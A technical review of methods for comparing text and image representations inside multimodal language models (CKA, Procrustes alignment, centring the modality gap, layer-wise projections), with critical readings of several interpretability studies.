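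**Centred kernel alignment (CKA).** Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed this measure for comparing neural networks. Let X hold the centred text vectors, one per row, and Y the centred image vectors in the same order. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is easier to understand in terms of tables. One table lists the dot product of every text with every other text, and another does the same for images. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) also describes it. It is 1 if the scenes have the same pattern of similarities in both modalities.

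Because the tables contain only comparisons within a modality, CKA doesn't change if someone shifts, rotates or uniformly rescales all the image vectors. Suppose the model stored the difference between cat and dog along the vertical axis for texts and along a third, perpendicular axis for images. CKA would still be 1, but D would be 0 after centring and retrieval would be no better than chance. A high CKA therefore can't show that the model uses the same directions for texts and images.

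CKA is also high by chance when there are few inputs and many dimensions. For n pairs of independent random vectors with equal variance in each of d dimensions, its expected value is roughly d/(n + d). With 100 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.98. Hidden states concentrate their variance in fewer dimensions, but even 50 dimensions with equal variance would give 0.33 for 100 pairs. With only two pairs, as in the toy example, CKA is always 1.

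**Alignment by rotation (Procrustes).** If the modalities do use different directions, one can look for the rotation that brings them together. With centred vectors, the task is to find a rotation Q and a scale α that minimise

E = Σᵢ |vᵢ′ − αQtᵢ′|² / Σᵢ |vᵢ′|²

A singular value decomposition of Σ vᵢ′tᵢ′ᵀ directly gives the best Q, which may include a reflection. E is the share of the image variance that the rotated texts do not account for.

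The method has the same problem with small samples. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular and of similar length, so a rotation can match 100 random texts to 100 random images very well. An unrestricted linear map can match them perfectly. The remedy is to reduce the vectors to perhaps 20 principal components, fit the rotation on half of the pairs, and measure E or retrieval on the rest. A good result on the new pairs means that both modalities arrange content in the same shape, but not that the model itself ever performs the rotation.

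| Measure | Effect of a larger offset | Effect of rotating the images | Value for unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched minus mismatched cosine | Usually shrinks | Falls | 0 |
| Retrieval among images | Can fall | Falls | 1/n |
| CKA | None | None | Above 0, and higher with more dimensions per input |
| Procrustes error, new pairs | None | None | About 100% or more |

Shuffling the pairs gives a chance baseline for all four, as it does for the choice of layer. When *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applied this correction to separately trained vision and language models, most of the convergence that earlier studies had reported with global measures such as CKA disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

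A single multimodal model adds a complication, because its texts and images pass through the same weights. When *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* replaced the images with noise, accuracy fell by 38 to 50 points, but the median CKA between visual and text tokens rose from 0.100 to 0.202. The study traces much of the similarity to the feed-forward networks, which push any input towards the same few directions. Its scores compare visual and text tokens within a prompt, so the numbers don't carry over to matched pairs, but the warning still applies. This is a reason to prefer D, because a similarity that every text shares with every image is equally present in matched and mismatched pairs, and the subtraction removes it.

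### The Semantic Hub study

The best-known use of a mismatched baseline is in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that a language model represents inputs with similar meanings close together in its middle layers, whether the input is English, Chinese, code, sound or a picture. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which one region of the brain combines information from the different senses.

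For images, they took 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO and compared the hidden states of the photographs and captions within LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B. At each layer, they subtracted the average cosine similarity of mismatched photograph-caption pairs from that of matching pairs. The difference was positive in both models, so on average a photograph lies closer to its own caption than to other captions.

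Wu, Yu and colleagues point out that neither model's training explicitly rewards such similarity. This argument is stronger for Chameleon than for LLaVA, because some of LLaVA's alignment may come from CLIP's training on captioned images. The baseline is also easy to beat, since most random captions describe an entirely different scene. The same study used a much harder control for text. It compared sentences with formal descriptions of their meaning, then swapped two names in the description, which changed the meaning but kept the same words. The sentences' hidden states were still more similar to those of the correct descriptions. An equivalent test for pictures would swap the colours of two objects in the caption.

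The study also examined individual visual tokens with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a middle-layer hidden state to find the closest word. The researchers showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images. In some middle layers, the closest word in the whole vocabulary was the right colour for just over 20% of the tokens, far above chance. However, the 2,304 tokens came from only four images, and the prompt asked for the colour before showing the picture, so the visual tokens could attend to the word "color". With ordinary photographs, LLaVA's visual tokens matched the label of the object they covered much better than a random label. In Chameleon this was true at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

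To test whether the shared representation affects answers, the researchers gave Chameleon images with two colours. At the patches of one colour, they replaced the hidden states from a chosen layer onwards with the output vector of a new colour's word minus that of the old colour's word. They then asked the model which two colours the image contained. An answer succeeded only if it named both the new colour and the untouched one, which rules out a general bias towards the new word. At the best layer, more than 80% of the 48 trials succeeded. With so few trials, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and choosing the best layer biases the result upwards. The experiment shows that Chameleon can use a colour word's vector in place of a patch, but not that it normally stores colours in that form, and the weak result with object labels gives some reason to doubt that it does.

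### Later support and challenges

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studied the same Chameleon model and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. With 10,000 photographs and captions, the median cosine similarity between image and text states stayed below 0.10 at every layer. A clustering algorithm also separated the states completely, with every cluster containing only text or only images. In LLaVA, by contrast, the two kinds of state mixed in the late layers.

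Both results for Chameleon can be true, because one study measured whether content makes a difference and the other measured the size of the gap between modalities. For example, if matched pairs had an average cosine of 0.08 and mismatched pairs 0.04, D would be positive even though the modalities were almost perpendicular. But "shared space" is a misleading description of a model in which no cluster contains both texts and images.

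*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) offers some support for a hub in LLaVA. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. When LLaVA defined a concept such as a clock and then described a picture of one, largely the same features were active. However, the features for the picture came from the model's written response, so both sets may reflect text about clocks. The paper also describes the result as qualitative.

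In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied five tasks in three models. For each task, they identified a small set of attention heads and neurons that accounts for most of the performance on the text version, and another for the image version. On average, the two sets shared only 18% of their components. Yet swapping the parts that process the question's tokens barely reduced performance, so different components were performing much the same function. Swapping the parts that process the picture or its text equivalent reduced performance severely. This is another reason to look for shared content at the question tokens rather than the visual tokens.

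The most detailed test of whether text and images use the same directions concerns arithmetic. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B addition and subtraction problems as text and as rendered images. For each condition, they trained 22 directions at layer 43 of 48 so that copying in another problem's coordinates along those directions made the model give the other problem's answer. They then tested directions trained for one condition on another. A score of 100% means the transferred directions work as well as those trained for that condition, and 0% means they work no better than random directions.

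| Transfer between text and image, same operation | Score |
|---|---|
| Same directions, unchanged | 53.2% |
| After a fitted rotation | 71.8% |
| After a fitted rotation and rescaling | 91.4% |
| After an unrestricted linear map | 96.3% |

For comparison, directions transferred unchanged between addition and subtraction within one modality scored 77.3%. Text and images therefore share some directions, but fewer than addition and subtraction do, and most of the remaining mismatch comes from rotation and scale. The scale from text to image was about 0.65, so the same change in a number moves the hidden state about two-thirds as far when the problem is an image. Juan and colleagues fitted the maps on some problems and tested them on others, which addresses the concern about overfitting. The need for rotation and scaling refines the hub hypothesis, which holds that the modalities line up without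 any transformation.

The same study addresses a confound that affects every measure here. A text problem and its image have the same answer, so their last-token states may be similar only because the model is about to write the same digit. The researchers split the 22 directions into 9 that the output step uses to choose a digit and 13 that it does not. Using only those 13, they still identified the right number for unseen values 75.5% of the time, against 5% by chance. Studies without such a split benefit from including scenes that differ in content but have the same answer.

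### When removing the gap helps

Centring makes a plot easier to read, but that does not mean the gap should always be removed. Sharma and Saxena compared four ways of removing it from CLIP and SigLIP vectors and measured the effect on three tasks. In classification, the model picks the class name closest to an image. In standard retrieval, it ranks images for a text or texts for an image. In mixed retrieval, it ranks texts and images together in one pool. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for classification and the change in scores, which run from 0 to 1, for both kinds of retrieval.

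| What they removed | Classification | Standard retrieval | Mixed retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each modality's average position along PC1 | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Each vector's whole coordinate on PC1 | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| The same, then rescaling vectors to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Each modality's full mean | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

The correction thus made the same vectors better for one task and worse for another. Mixed retrieval improved because the gap had made it almost impossible: as with the text cat and the text dog, items that matched the query's modality but not its content ranked first. Before any correction, the score was 0.0002 in the larger of the study's two comparisons.

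Classification can suffer because shifting the images is not neutral. If one subtracts a fixed vector a from an image x, its score for the class name c becomes

(x − a) · c = x · c − a · c

The last term differs from class to class, so the shift favours some class names over others. Removing the average position along PC1 changed 27% of the predictions but lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points, because 7.8% of all answers went from right to wrong and 5.8% went from wrong to right. Rescaling does more harm because removing a coordinate leaves some vectors shorter than others, and scaling them all back to length 1 changes the order of the candidates.

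The size of the remaining gap did not predict any of these results. The operations in the first two rows of the table left gaps of 0.05821 and 0.05817 and worsened classification, while full centring improved it.

These figures come from models whose final vectors are meant to be compared by similarity, and Sharma and Saxena don't extend them to models that generate text. If centring improves retrieval from LLaVA's middle layer, that shows the layer contains matching content that a researcher can recover, but not whether the offset helps or hinders the model itself. The best default for the plot is to subtract the full means of matched pairs, without rescaling afterwards, and show the uncentred version alongside so that readers can see how large the offset was.

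## What projections have shown about text and images across layers

Subtracting the offset shows how well text and image content line up at one layer, but not whether their states move closer together as they pass through the model. Some published plots show two separate clouds at every layer, while others show a single cloud by the last layer. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers chose to plot.

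### Separate cones in frozen language models

An early account is Shukor and Cord's *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024). They connected encoders for images, video and sound to Vicuna-7B, a text model, and trained only the connectors, so the language model's weights never adapted to images. They trained variants of LLaVA-1.5 the same way.

For each input, the text tokens and the image tokens were averaged separately, and the averages were compared by cosine similarity. Text averages were similar to one another, as were image averages, but the similarity between text and image averages was only about 0.1 in Vicuna and 0.15 in the LLaVA variant. Each modality occupied its own narrow cone, a bundle of vectors that point in roughly the same direction. A t-SNE plot of the tokens at layer 24 of 32 also showed the two modalities separated.

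The same paper reports that text and images become more aligned with depth, which seems to contradict the earlier result. But this result uses a different measure, the highest cosine similarity between any visual token and any caption token. For an image with 576 visual tokens and a 12-token caption, that is the maximum over 6,912 pairs. One pair can move closer while the average text and image tokens stay far apart, so the two results can both be true.

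Shukor and Cord also looked at what each layer adds to the hidden states. These additions were much more alike across text and images than the states themselves, with similarities of up to 0.45 in Vicuna and 0.58 in the LLaVA variant. They conclude that the layers gradually move the text and image cones closer together, and that this helps a text model handle images.

A small calculation shows why that need not involve content. Suppose a text state and an image state start out perpendicular, each with length 3, and the layers add the same vector to both, at right angles to each. Once the additions have reached length 1, the cosine between the states is

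1 / (9 + 1) = 0.1

although the additions are identical. Once they have reached length 3, it is 9/18, or 0.5. The similarity has risen steadily with depth, and it would have done so for a text about dogs and a picture of a bridge. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* makes this objection to the whole practice of reading a rising similarity curve as integration, because a single score cannot separate shared content from directions that the layers add to every input.

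Shukor and Cord compared successive checkpoints of one model, as well as several variants, and found that alignment was also correlated with better benchmark scores and fewer hallucinations (mentions of objects that aren't in the picture). Most things improve together during training, so the correlation between checkpoints is weak evidence that alignment causes the better scores.

The separation is already present at the input. *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?* (Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues, 2024) includes a UMAP plot of the vectors that enter the language model, in which the image vectors form a cluster away from the text. The paper investigates why adding a picture to a question in another language makes LLaVA more likely to answer in English. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding a picture lowered the share of answers in the right language by 6 to 14 percentage points.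 Replacing the language model with a Chinese–English one reduced the loss for Chinese questions by 17 points. Yet the image vectors had much the same internal structure in two models that the team trained with different language models. The fault therefore came mostly from how the language model processed the image vectors, which the plot does not show.

### SEAM and its two plots

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, pair two notations for the same object:

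- chess positions as a line of characters (FEN) or a drawn board
- molecules as a character string (SMILES) or a structural diagram
- tunes in ABC notation, which uses letters, or as sheet music
- graphs as a matrix of zeros and ones or a drawing of points and lines

The text and image match, with small exceptions. For instance, a FEN line records castling rights, which a board doesn't show, but this affects very few questions. There are 3,200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The table gives percentages for four of the 21 models. Agreement is how often a model chose the same option for the text and the image.

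| Model | Text | Image | Agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 63.2 | 62.7 | 53.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 82.7 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.7 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.3 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 25.7 |

The last column adapts a baseline from Tang and colleagues to unequal accuracies. If a model with text accuracy p and image accuracy q answered the two versions independently and spread its mistakes evenly, it would agree with itself at a rate of

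pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/3

Actual agreement is only 7 to 11 points higher, and some of that difference comes from questions that are easy in either form. With these accuracies, GPT-5 could reach at most 82.8% agreement. These models are from 2025, but the accuracy gap persists in newer ones.

The gap also varies by subject. GPT-5 did slightly better with chess boards (74.6%) than with FEN (71.0%), but much worse with sheet music (34.3%) than with ABC notation (80.6%).

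To look for a cause inside the models, Tang and colleagues gave the two Qwen models SEAM inputs as text alone, as images alone, and as both together. They averaged the final layer's hidden states over all tokens and plotted the results using t-SNE with a perplexity of 30. For comparison, they did the same with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The three kinds of input mixed in the CIFAR-100 plots but formed distinct clusters in the SEAM plots. Tang and colleagues infer that the models align text and images for simple categories but fail to form unified representations when reasoning about equivalent notations. They argue that if the models simply kept the modalities apart, both data sets would have separated.

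However, the two data sets differ in their texts as well as their difficulty. The CIFAR-100 texts were class labels, such as "apple", so there were at most 100 different texts, each a few tokens long. The SEAM texts were whole notations. With averages taken over all tokens, this difference alone could produce the contrast.

Suppose each input starts with the same 20 formatting tokens. These make up 91% of the average for a two-token label (20/22) and 83% for a small photograph of four visual tokens, so both averages consist mostly of the same vectors and are close together. They make up only 12% for 150 tokens of notation and 9% for a diagram of 200 visual tokens, so those two averages differ about as much as the notation and diagram do. These token counts are illustrative, and the inputs may not have shared any formatting. Either way, a fairer comparison would need CIFAR-100 texts of about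 the same length as the notations.

The SEAM text inputs also left out the question and contained only the notation. The models had nothing to solve, so the plot shows their hidden states while reading a chess position or a molecule and provides little evidence about reasoning. This omission matters little for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because its scores on the questions were not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

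Another problem is that Tang and colleagues extracted hidden states from every layer but plotted only those from the last. In that layer, a text token's state mainly serves to predict the next token, such as the continuation of a partial SMILES string. A visual token has no next word to predict, so its state may differ from a text token's in the last layer even if the two matched in the middle layers.

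Finally, the plots come without any measure of separation in the full hidden-state space. t-SNE can produce clean clusters from a tiny difference in distance, so a reader cannot tell whether the gap for SEAM is large or small.

Text and images from CIFAR-100 do not overlap in every model. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) includes two-dimensional PCA plots of the data set in two versions of CLIP and in FLAVA, a related model. Text and images fall in completely separate regions in all three. Simple categories alone therefore do not make the modalities overlap, though these plots differ from SEAM's in both model and method.

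### Three designs trained alike

Most comparisons between models mix up the effects of design, data and size. Suharitdamrong and colleagues avoided this by training one in-context model and two layer-wise models in the same way. They projected individual text and image tokens onto three principal components at every layer. The main plots use a language model with half a billion parameters.

In the in-context model, text and image tokens formed separate cones in the middle layers and merged over the last layers. In both layer-wise models, the image tokens stayed separate from the text tokens at every layer. The researchers note that this separation follows almost directly from the design, because the language model never transforms these image vectors.

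The merger of text and images in the in-context model could be an artifact of projecting to three dimensions. If the text and image averages are 10 units apart at every layer, the formula for the modality offset shows that this adds 25 to the variance in that direction. When the variance within each modality is at most 4, as it might be in the middle layers, PC1 shows the gap. If that variance grows to 100 in three other directions by the last layer, those directions take up all three axes, and the gap disappears from the plot even though the averages are still 10 units apart. The researchers' CKA curves compare layers within one modality, so they can't show whether this happened. Plotting the distance between the averages at each layer, divided by the spread along the same direction, would show whether the gap really shrank.

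The in-context model had the best benchmark results overall, but the layer-wise model that uses the ordinary attention layers came close and beat it on some tasks. That model's image tokens never merged with its text tokens in the projections, so a model can use images well without such a merger.

The in-context model's lead was largest on video and on tasks that require reading text in pictures. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that convergence with language helps with reading, but their intervention tested another explanation. They removed the finest spatial detail from the visual hidden states, and the in-context model's performance dropped the most, especially on documents and charts. This is good evidence that the model relies on fine detail, but it doesn't establish whether convergence also helps.

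*Through the LENS* (2026) measures the mixing of text and images without relying on a few axes. It divides the hidden states into thousands of local regions and counts a region as mixed if neither text nor images dominate it. LLaVA has no mixed regions at layer 8, 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. By this count, text and images mix more with depth, but 472 is only 5.7% of the regions. The text and image clouds can therefore overlap in a plot even when most local regions are dominated by one modality.

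In the mixed regions the study selected, the image patches and words had related meanings. A second model followed a different curve, in which images and text mixed early, partly separated and then mixed again. The study links this to DeepStack, which adds new visual features in the first few layers.

### The shape of each cloud

How two clouds look in a plot depends on their shapes as well as the distance between them. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) measured these shapes in LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion. Both models are built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model, but OmniFusion has a more elaborate connector.

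One of their measures is anisotropy:

A = σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the centred token vectors at a layer. This is the explained variance of PC1 when PCA uses one modality alone. The other measure, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many directions the tokens vary in locally. For each token, one divides the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, the share of tokens with a ratio below μ should be

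F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

and fitting this curve gives d. In two dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 41% further away than the first. In 20 dimensions it is only 3.5% further, because there are so many more ways to be at nearly the same distance.

The intrinsic dimension of text tokens fell to about 20 within the first few layers of both models, so a two-dimensional plot omits most of the directions in which they vary, even locally. Image tokens had a higher intrinsic dimension in OmniFusion than in LLaVA-NeXT. Their anisotropy rose and then fell with depth in LLaVA-NeXT, but stayed low in OmniFusion. One direction therefore dominates LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens only at some depths, and the cloud of image tokens may change from elongated to round without moving closer to the text.

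These numbers come from only 16 science questions, which yielded 21,964 visual tokens. A token's nearest neighbours probably include patches of the same picture, so the estimate may describe variation within pictures more than variation between them. A single massive activation can also inflate anisotropy.

The paper also finds that text tokens change almost linearly from layer to layer, but the evidence for this is weaker still. It comes from 1,563 text vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and an unrestricted linear map can fit almost any change in so few vectors exactly. The 21,964 visual tokens give a more meaningful test of linearity.

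### Whether visual tokens arrive with their meaning

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process then Retrieve* that visual tokens may need little change inside the language model if an encoder has already done most of the visual processing. They mainly studied PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, using 100 to 200 captioned pictures.

Shanbhag and colleagues first examined nearest neighbours at the input. For two image patches, one showing a blueberry and the other a dog's eye, the nearest patches were visually related. For words such as "car", the nearest vocabulary entries were mostly variants of the word, followed by meaningless fragments. They conclude that visual tokens are already rich in meaning at the input, while text tokens acquire meaning as they pass through the layers. However, they chose both patches by hand, and patches may resemble each other through colour and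 texture alone. They also cite *LatentLens*, a 2026 study by Krojer and colleagues, which found that visual tokens at the input resemble text states from later layers more than those from early ones.

In the same study, the cosine between a visual token's state at one layer and at the next stayed high up to layer 10 and then fell gradually to about 0.91. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) found the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the cosine between neighbouring layers never fell below 0.92.

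A cosine of 0.92 between consecutive layers is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because changes can accumulate. It corresponds to a turn of 23 degrees, and thirty such turns in unrelated directions would leave a cosine of 0.92³⁰, or about 0.08, between the first state and the last. The cosine also depends on the length of the state. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to a state of length 100 leaves a cosine of 0.995 between the old and new states, but adding the same vector to a state of length 20 leaves 0.894. Shukor and Cord found that the states of visual tokens are often much longer than those of text tokens, so they would turn less even if the layers added just as much to both. Comparing each layer with the input, after removing the average state, would be more informative.

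The most direct evidence comes from activation patching, which copies hidden states from one place in a model's computation to another. Shanbhag and colleagues copied hidden states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, separately for visual and text tokens. They measured how much the model's output probabilities changed using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The average was 0.20 for visual tokens and 34.23 for text tokens.

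The comparison is uneven because the text positions include the last one, from which the model produces its answer. Overwriting that state with one from layer 3 is bound to ruin the output. The effect for visual tokens may be small because their states barely changed or because the last layers hardly use them. Copying early visual states into the middle layers had a larger effect, 0.89 on average, which suggests that the middle layers use visual tokens more than the last layers do.

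Encoder-free models show that visual tokens don't always carry meaning in the earliest layers. Gemma 4 12B starts with little more than pixels, and Harwath and colleagues found that its early layers do the work of an encoder. For images, they do it less well than a dedicated encoder. A classifier using the states at layer 10 recognised 53.7% of pet breeds, compared with 92.9% using SigLIP2.

In the same model, the hidden states for speech reflected sound in earlier layers and meaning in later ones. They matched the sound spectrum best at layer 3, individual speech sounds at layer 8 and words at layer 9. From layer 10 on, they increasingly matched a separate text model's vectors for the transcripts, so they came to carry the content of the equivalent text. The measure, a form of canonical correlation, fits linear maps before comparing the vectors, so it doesn't show that speech and text vectors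 lie close together.

### Why the findings differ

| Study | Models | Vectors and layers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and Cord | Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.5 variants, frozen language model | Averages and single tokens, all layers | Cosine, t-SNE | Separate cones, but the best-matching tokens grow closer |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 72B | Averages over all tokens, last layer | t-SNE | CIFAR-100 mixed, SEAM separate |
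| Suharitdamrong and colleagues | Three designs, half-billion-parameter language model | Single tokens, all layers | PCA in three dimensions | Late merger in the in-context design only |
| *Through the LENS* | LLaVA and a DeepStack model | Single tokens, several layers | Share of mixed regions | Rises to 5.7% in LLaVA |
| Mussabayev and Mussabayev | LLaVA-NeXT, OmniFusion | Single tokens, all layers | Anisotropy, intrinsic dimension | Shapes depend on the connector |
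| Shanbhag and colleagues | Mainly PaliGemma-3B | Single tokens, all layers | Cosine between layers, patching | Visual tokens change little until late |
| Harwath and colleagues | Gemma 4 12B, Inkling-Small | Token sets, all layers | CKA under changed context | Image states in Gemma ignore text until about layer 12 |

The last three rows don't measure the distance between text and images at all, so they cannot contradict the others about a merger. Among the first four, the choice between single tokens and averages probably matters most. Averaging cancels much of the variation between tokens but leaves the offset between the modalities intact. If that offset has length |d| and single tokens have a standard deviation of s along it, the groups are |d|/s standard deviations apart. For averages of n independent tokens, the figure is

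√n · |d| / s

Suppose the text and image groups are 2 standard deviations apart when each point is a single token. A line halfway between them then puts 16% of the tokens on the wrong side, and the groups visibly overlap. If each point were instead the average of 100 independent tokens, the groups would be 20 standard deviations apart and would not visibly overlap. Tokens from the same picture resemble one another, so averaging separates real groups less than this. Even so, a plot of single tokens can show the groups overlapping while a plot of averages from the same model shows two separate clusters, and both plots would be accurate.

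How separate text and images appear also depends on whether the researcher removed the constant offset between them. The plots by Tang and by Suharitdamrong use raw vectors, so any such offset shows up as separation. The Semantic Hub study instead compared matched with mismatched pairs, so it could find shared content in LLaVA's middle layers even if a large offset remained there.

The choice of layer to plot matters because text and visual tokens change at different depths. In Suharitdamrong's in-context model, text tokens changed most in the early layers and visual tokens in the late ones, so a plot of a middle layer shows them at different stages. Comparing models at the same relative depth doesn't solve this problem. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* used the logit lens to find where each modality's predictions are halfway to their final form. Between LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 13B version, this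 point moved from 69% to 82% of the model's depth for visual tokens and from 72% to 65% for text.

Model design also explains some of the differences between findings, since models differ in where image features enter and in whether training adapted the language model to images. Any claim that text and images merge at some depth should therefore name the model.

### Disagreements that remain

These explanations leave some conflicts unresolved, including one about the last layers of ordinary in-context models. Suharitdamrong and colleagues saw text and images merge there, while Tang and colleagues saw them separate, although both used language models from the Qwen2.5 family. The difference might come from averaging, the bare notations, or the gap in size between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. Plotting single tokens and averages from the same SEAM inputs would show how much of the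 difference comes from averaging.

Studies also disagree about which layers move information from the image into the text. Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that visual information goes largely unused until the final layers, because attention to visual tokens in PaliGemma-3B peaks at layer 16 of 18. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* found that attention from text to image falls tenfold over the first four layers. The task explains some of this difference, since Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that attention to the image stays high into the deep layers when the model has to read text in a picture. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what information moves, and blocking attention gives stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues did this in LLaVA models and found that most of the transfer from image to question happens in the lower and middle layers, although this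 may not apply to PaliGemma.

The hardest question is how much of the similarity between text and images in late layers reflects content. The related patches and words in *Through the LENS* and the higher similarity of matched than mismatched pairs in the Semantic Hub study suggest that some of it does. But *The Alignment Illusion* found higher similarity when noise replaced the picture, so a good part of any rise in similarity may come from the layers themselves. To separate the two effects, a study could run matched pairs, mismatched pairs and noise through the same model and report the similarity for all three at every layer. If similarity rises more with depth for matched pairs than for mismatched ones, content is bringing the modalities closer together, but if it rises equally in all three cases, the layers are moving every input in the same direction regardless of content.

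## Reading clusters as kinds of reasoning

Papers that plot hidden states often interpret clusters as different ways of reasoning. This interpretation requires evidence that the model works through the prompts in each cluster differently, because prompts can also cluster when they share a layout or vocabulary, or pose the same kind of problem.

### Moral dilemmas in text and pictures

Yang and colleagues tested whether pictures change the moral decisions of multimodal models. Their program generates variants of 23 dilemmas, such as a runaway trolley and a sinking lifeboat. It draws each one as a scene from a simple computer game and prints the description inside the picture. Six models answered questions like "Will you press the button?" in three conditions:

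- text: the description alone
- caption: the model's own account of the scene and its transcription of the printed text, both from separate passes
- image: the picture, including the printed text

The prompt always asked for only "yes" or "no".

The best-controlled experiment keeps the characters' attributes fixed and varies the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed from 1:10 to 10:1. With text, the probability that Llama-3.2-90B acted was about 0.1 at 1:10 and 0.6 at 10:1. With images, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. Net benefit, or lives saved minus lives sacrificed, ranges from −9 to 9, so each additional net life saved raised the probability on average by about 2.8 percentage points with text and at most 0.3 with images.

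Captions mostly produced the same curves as text. Among the other models, Qwen3-VL-8B also became much less sensitive to the numbers when given images. The drop was smaller in its 32-billion-parameter version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. LLaVA-v1.6-34B barely responded to the numbers in any condition, but it rarely acted when given text and almost always acted when given images.

This is good evidence that several models give less weight to the number of lives when a dilemma is presented as a picture. Simple misreading is an unlikely cause, because every model's transcriptions in this experiment matched the printed text by at least 95%. But the picture isn't responsible for every change in the study. Intending the harm rather than causing it as a side effect lowered Llama's log-odds of acting by 0.42 with text and by 0.24 with captions, and raised them by 0.06 with images. More than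 a third of the change from text to images therefore appeared with captions, which are also text.

Yang and colleagues conclude that images activate "intuition-like pathways" that override more deliberate reasoning. They borrow the idea from psychology, where experiments support it by showing that a distracting memory task interferes with people's cost-benefit judgements. The experiments with models include no comparable test. The models could write only "yes" or "no", so they could not write out any reasoning in any condition.

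A less dramatic explanation is that a model given the picture must find the numbers in the printed text and weigh them before it writes its first word. In the caption condition, it has already transcribed them. Sun and colleagues found that transcribing in a separate pass restored Qwen3-VL-8B's arithmetic scores, which fits this account. Testing the models on an image of the printed description without the scene would help to check it. If the curve were just as flat, the scene would not be the cause. Letting the models write out their working in all three conditions would test the idea about deliberation.

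### What the plot adds to the dilemma study

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues use t-SNE to make three-dimensional plots of hidden states from just before the output of the two Qwen3-VL models. They colour each dot by the value the model's answer favoured: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. They judge by eye that the dots form roughly separate clusters, and conclude that the larger model captures the moral meaning of these values somewhat better.

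The clusters may reflect different stories rather than different kinds of reasoning. Each dilemma sets a fixed pair of values against each other, or one group's lives against another's. Purity is at stake in only four of the 23, including one about eating with unwashed hands and one about a teenage party, so a cluster of "purity" dots may be a cluster of prompts about hygiene and parties. The study's own check of its pictures makes this more likely. When Yang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of words from the scene captions, the words for each value formed a separate group, with "unhygienic" near purity and "law" near authority. This involved no moral decision, so vocabulary alone can produce such clusters.

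Within a single dilemma, the colour can also match the answer. In the hand-washing story, the question is whether to respect an elder's authority and allow the meal, so "yes" favours authority and "no" favours purity. Hidden states just before the output have to differ between "yes" and "no", regardless of what the model represents about values. Rewording the question so that each value is sometimes the "yes" answer would separate the effect of the value from the effect of the answer.

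The plot also fits poorly with the model's behaviour. The clusters overlap most in the caption condition, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that converting a picture into text burdens the model's moral interpretation. But in the experiment on numbers of lives, the model made much the same decisions with captions as with text, and different ones with images. Someone with only the plot would have expected captions, rather than images, to change the decisions. The behavioural result doesn't depend on the plot, which adds little to it.

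### A direction between reasoning and memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made a more careful case for a similar kind of claim. They looked for a difference between questions that a model has to work out and questions that it can answer from memory. They studied four families of text-only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used three sets of questions on each side:

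| Reasoning | Memory |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school arithmetic | PopQA, facts about people, places and things |
| MGSM, the same kind of problem in ten other languages | The humanities part of C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark |
| MMLU-Pro questions that GPT-4o rated above 0.5 for reasoning | The remaining MMLU-Pro questions |

For each question, they recorded the last token's hidden state h. At each layer, they then computed

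r = mean of h over reasoning questions − mean of h over memory questions

The reasoning and memory questions form two groups in two-dimensional PCA plots of a middle layer, and PC1 captures most of the difference between the groups' averages.

Hong and colleagues checked whether a more superficial difference explained the separation between the groups. The pattern held for multiple-choice and open questions, for English and Chinese, and for different subjects within MMLU-Pro. A question's position along r also correlated with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needs (rank correlation 0.84 in Llama-3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B). Programming tasks, which plausibly need both reasoning and memory, fell near the boundary.

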